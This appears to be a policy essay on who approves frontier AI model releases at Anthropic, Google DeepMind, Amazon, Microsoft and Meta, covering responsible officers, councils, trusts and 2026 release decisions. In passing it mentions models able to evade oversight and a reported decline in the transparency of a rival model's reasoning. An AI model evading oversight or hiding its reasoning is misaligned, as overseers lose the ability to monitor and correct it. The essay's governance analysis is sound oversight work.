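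However, he does badly on the financial test. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the company's filing that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. When the company listed on the stock market in November, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026) valued each stake at about $20 billion. A one-dollar fall in the share price costs each co-founder about $240 million on paper. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, but people who plan to fund charities with their shares still have a reason to care about the share price.

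He is also chief science officer, which sounds very much like a job running research. If so, the EU Code's model arrangement would require Anthropic to give the risk-monitoring role to somebody else.

A co-founder in this post probably has the power to stop a launch, but it is less clear that he would want to. Kaplan's defence of dropping the pause pledge doesn't resolve that doubt, because even if he sincerely believes that unilateral pauses make the world less safe, that belief would make him less likely to impose one.

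### The founders' votes and the trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its listing, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders would hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Kaplan is therefore one of the seven people behind the founders' vote, as well as an employee under Amodei. As of the filing, the board's chair was Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, so an RSO who wanted to take a complaint past the chief executive would be taking it to a board that she chairs.

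The main check is the trust, which generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its class of stock has no economic value, so the trustees don't gain when a model ships. But replacing directors is a slow way to influence a release that is a week away. Outside the marginal-risk cases, the RSP does not give the trust a vote on the release decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly.

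Outside investors would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma says a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year before suing, and must stay above that level throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

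The trust's appointments give that last remark some support. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has a background in law and government, though Anthropic noted when he was appointed that he had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. Trustees with these backgrounds are well placed to notice a bad process, but they would probably need outside experts to tell them that a biological weapons test was too easy. This makes their new power to request external reviews more valuable than it looks.

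The filing also describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. The RSP's governance section gives this committee no specific role, so its authority over the RSO is unclear.

### The November 2026 decisions

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two judgments can both be true because one is about a single model and the other is about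 the direction of the company's research.

The determination activated part of the RSP. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and have at least one disinterested outsider review its Risk Reports. Anthropic deserves some credit for concluding that it had crossed the threshold. Four months earlier, in July, it had narrowed the threshold so that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. Securities law also gave it a strong reason not to keep such a conclusion from investors.

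The quoted passage and the RSP's definition of the threshold both attribute the determination to "we". The RSO's six duties include interpreting and applying the policy, so the decision falls within the RSO's role, but that is not evidence that the RSO made it.

It is clearer who made the second decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

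This is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a model even without its old pledge. It is much weaker evidence about the RSO, because a release needs two approvals and Amodei, the chief executive, can block a release by withholding his. A harder test would be an RSO refusing to approve a model that Amodei wants to release, at a cost that shareholders notice. The November delay was not that test, because the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

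## Councils and executives at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, allows a model that has crossed a threshold to go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google does not identify this function by person, job title or committee, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a particular officer to approve a release. The frameworks Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025 were more specific than Google's, while Meta referred to an unnamed leadership team.

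### How the councils left Google's framework

Two internal councils at Google DeepMind seem like natural candidates to be accountable for its frontier safety framework. The company's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's general rules for its AI work. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

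Both councils had a formal role in version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted that February. When a model reached an "alert threshold", an early warning set below the capability threshold, the company needed a response plan, with review and approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the two councils "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was carrying out the framework. The wording let Google use any of the three councils or another body, so an outsider could not have predicted which would handle a given case.

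Google dropped the governance section from version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It restored one in version 3.1, but the new section is three sentences long and names no council. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't say who holds them. The phrase closely follows the EU Code, which Google has signed, so the version that goes to the EU's AI Office may well contain the missing details.

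### Who approves a Gemini release?

The best public answer is in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. It says Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum "which approves model releases". This forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most launches, though the report came out two months before version 3.1 and does not make the connection.

| Body | Who leads it | What it does | Decides or advises |
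|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not given in Google's description | Reviews model launches | Approves releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations | Advises teams; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Works on extreme risks from AGI | Could approve response plans under version 2.0; current powers unclear |
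| AGI Futures Council | Not given; members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Considers long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations |

So the two councils with well-known leaders mostly appear to advise, and the members of the body that approves releases are not publicly known. Most of the tests of independence therefore can't be applied. A forum full of security specialists and biologists would be a serious check on a launch, much stronger than one made up mainly of people who had spent the past year building Gemini.

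The council leaders are easier to assess. King was still vice president for responsibility in February 2026, when she co-signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Her job appears to be the furthest from shipping products, while Ibrahim's is closer because a chief operating officer has to keep the whole organisation on schedule. Google's description of the councils doesn't give their leaders' start dates or reporting lines.

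Legg was still chief AGI scientist on 17 September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Financial Times. He had warned that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety measures, and he called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models worth considering. In the same week, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI's Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. This suggests that senior people at DeepMind take the risks seriously. But criticising a rival's model carries little risk for them, and knowing whether Legg's council has ever objected to a Gemini launch would be more informative.

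### Launch week at Google

Google has two thresholds for models that might help with biological weapons. The upper one, a Critical Capability Level, covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower one, a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe.

Staff first run "early warning evaluations" and bring in internal and outside experts "as needed". If they conclude that the model is below both thresholds, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework and the governance function does not have to review the model, though the Launch Review forum presumably still would.

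Google explained in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it labels the model as having reached that level and adds the corresponding safeguards. Staff would test those safeguards and assess the remaining risk in writing. At the upper threshold, they would also need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. The governance function would then decide.

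Like Anthropic, Google can consider the "marginal risk" argument about rivals' models. But Google's framework has no equivalent of the board and trust approval that Anthropic needs when it relies heavily on that argument.

If the safety team still objects to a launch, an outsider can't tell whether the objection would go to King, Legg, Google's senior management or Alphabet's directors, because Google mentions "escalation procedures" but does not describe them. Some directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but it focuses on the long-term development of AGI, so it is poorly suited to disputes over an imminent launch.

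Google's employees might also be using the model already. For misuse risks such as biological weapons, the framework requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before external deployment, but not before internal use. For models that can speed up AI research or evade oversight, high-risk internal uses also need the governance function's approval.

### What Google's safety reports reveal

Google faced something like the launch-week problem with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model. It initially could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis satisfied the company that it had not. A careful process should work this way, but a company could also talk itself into such a judgment, so it would help to know who accepted the second analysis.

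Soon afterwards, version 3.0 of the framework redefined the risk in terms of expected real-world harm. As a result, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons, although Deep Think had. Google considers the new definition better calibrated, and it kept the safeguards as a precaution. But under version 2.0, a response plan went to the councils when a model triggered an alert. Anyone who can redefine an alert can therefore affect which models get a senior review, even without making the release decision.

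Google wrote that "we deemed" Gemini 3 Pro acceptable for deployment. This wording attributes the decision to the company but does not identify who made it.

Google had to make a more consequential judgment about Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research are becoming automated. A different conclusion could have put Google at its threshold for accelerating AI development, where it recommends much stronger security against theft of the model. A month later, Anthropic concluded that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so both could be right, but a conclusion like Google's needs an identifiable person to defend it.

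The names on Google's public announcements are only a rough guide to who that would be. Four Flynn, King and Dragan signed *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the September 2025 announcement of version 3.0. Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the October 2026 post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Dragan is the only person who signed both, so she is a sensible person to ask about the framework, though signing a blog post doesn't show that she has authority over a release.

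### Outside criticism of Google

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the GovAI team, makes a similar complaint. It welcomes the lower thresholds and tighter security but calls the governance section "thin". The author wants Google to specify who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google could answer these basic questions in a page without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

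Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google chose not to write a separate document for regulators, which the author also tentatively welcomes. I agree that one framework is easier to follow than two. But if this is the document California enforces, the state would have very little to hold Google to on who decides.

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of the company's promises, including its pledge at the Seoul summit to be transparent about how it carried out safety evaluations. In a statement, a Google spokesperson did not say whether the company had submitted the model to the British or American government's safety institute for testing. Google published a report weeks after the release, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and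 Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Version 2.0, which was in force at the time, named three councils. None of them had a stated duty to publish the results on time, so a reporter who wanted an explanation could call the press office but had no particular person to ask for.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. By December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers, some of the companies had updated theirs. The February versions are therefore better evidence of how each company first assigned the decision than of who makes it now.

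Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework was the most specific about who is accountable. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the team that ran the tests reports this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews and approves the safeguards, and considers the safety evaluation when deciding whether to launch the model.

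In launch week, a report that Amazon's model exceeds the threshold would go directly to the executive waiting to launch it. That executive does badly on the first test of independence, but could not easily bury the report because the security chief and the lawyers would also receive it. The weak point is that Amazon requires the report only when a model exceeds the threshold. The evidence in launch week is inconclusive, so a testing team under pressure could decide that it has nothing to report yet.

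Rohit Prasad ran Amazon's AGI group when the company published its framework. In December 2025 Amazon announced that he was leaving and that Peter DeSantis, another senior vice president, would lead a new organisation covering its AI models, chips and quantum computing, reporting to the chief executive, Andy Jassy. Because the framework refers to a job and not to Prasad, the duty would have passed to his successor without an amendment. DeSantis took on broader commercial responsibilities than a safety decision-maker would ideally have.

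Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive the test results and a recommendation, and must judge whether there is a credible case that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk. If Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

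The decision about the launch-week model would therefore go to somebody whose job includes governance, which is better than leaving it to the product team alone. But Microsoft did not name the officers, and because they could delegate, it is harder to tell how senior the decision-maker would be. The obvious candidate for framework owner is the chief responsible AI officer, who was Natasha Crampton when the framework came out. Her office sets the company's internal rules for responsible AI. But the framework did not reserve the final decision for her post, so she may have been an adviser to the people who decided, or one of their delegates.

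Microsoft also put the framework under its ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. This arrangement is closer to the EU Code's separation of roles than anything in the public version of Google's framework.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework left the release decision to "a leadership team", which could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not specify who belonged to the team or whether a majority or one senior member would settle disagreements.

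In mid-2025 Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer. It later adopted its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Wang would be a natural person to approve a release, but running the lab does not by itself make him the framework's owner. If he holds both roles, the person who judges the risk is also the person who most needs the launch. The board has no stated power over deployment, so it is unclear who could overrule him.

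Meta does publish safety findings, including a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report among other documents, and usefully proposes that readers should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. I would add that readers should also be able to see who accepted the remaining risk.

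### Should a committee or a named officer decide?

Committees have advantages over a single officer. OpenAI went for months without a head of Preparedness, but its Safety Advisory Group could still review models. A good committee also includes people who understand biology, computer security and law, and few individuals understand all three. Committees are also harder to pressure. An executive who wants a launch can take a single officer aside, question their judgment and imply that their bonus depends on approving it.

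This last advantage depends on the members being independent of each other. If all eight report to the same executive, or most of them defer to a forceful chair, pressure on one person is enough. Committees can also make it easier to give in to pressure, since each member can tell themselves that somebody else would have objected if the problem were serious.

When a company names a responsible officer, journalists, regulators and employees know whom to ask why a report is late or a threshold has moved, and the officer knows that they will ask. People can also see when the post is vacant, as they could at OpenAI. When Google took its councils out of the framework, no post was left empty, and a reader would have had to compare two versions of the document to spot the change.

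Naming an accountable officer is not enough. An officer without a veto can be blamed for other people's decisions, and even a powerful post can go to someone with a very large stake in the company, as with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Replacing the officer with an anonymous committee would not solve these problems, because they come from the officer's powers and incentives.

A committee should assess ambiguous evidence, because that work benefits from many kinds of expertise, and it should record any dissent. Accepting the remaining risk is a single decision, so one named officer should have to sign it. Google already has the committees, and could get most of the benefit of a named officer by publishing who chairs the Launch Review forum and whose signature a release needs.
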